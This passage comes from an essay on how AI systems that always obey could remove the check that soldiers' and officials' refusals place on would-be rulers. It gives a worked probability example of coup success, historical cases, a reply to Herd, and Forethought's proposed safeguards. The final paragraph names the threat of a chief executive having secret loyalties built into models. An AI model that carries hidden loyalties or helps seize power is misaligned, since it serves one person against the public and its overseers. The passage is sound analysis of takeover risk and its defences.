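This argument hardly depends on who happened to take power. Zinoviev might have ruled instead of Stalin if events had gone differently, but he would also have needed soldiers and officials. The argument also avoids some of the difficulties of comparing AI systems with rulers, because it requires only that an AI be able to do the work of the people a ruler depends on, not that it want power or resemble Stalin.

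Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If machines that always obey replace 15 of the commanders, it rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. This calculation assumes that commanders decide independently, but real commanders try to guess what the others will do. Refusals can therefore spread quickly, but commanders may also obey because the others seem to be obeying.

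Needing other people's help has often failed to restrain rulers. Stalin needed many officials and policemen to collectivize the farms, and nearly all of them did what he wanted. Leopold needed soldiers in the Congo and found them. Replacing these people with machines would have removed a check that wasn't working. The loss would probably be greater in a democracy, where more officials would refuse such orders.

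Herd largely agrees about the mechanism. He writes that rulers have treated their subjects according to how much they needed their loyalty, and that a ruler with an ASI wouldn't need it. But he thinks such a ruler would also have no reason to exploit or fear people, so how he treated them would depend entirely on the ruler's own preferences. That makes it more important who the ruler is and more dangerous to rely on his goodwill.

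Historical cases can't show whether AI systems will obey one person, because that depends on how people build them. Forethought expects leaders to press for obedient systems, particularly in a crisis, and warns that a company's chief executive might have AI researchers build secret loyalties into later models. It recommends training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several independent developers, and ensuring that no one person commands enough of it to seize power. These measures would restore some of the risk of refusal that rulers used to face, but people would have to adopt them before a ruler no longer needed human soldiers.
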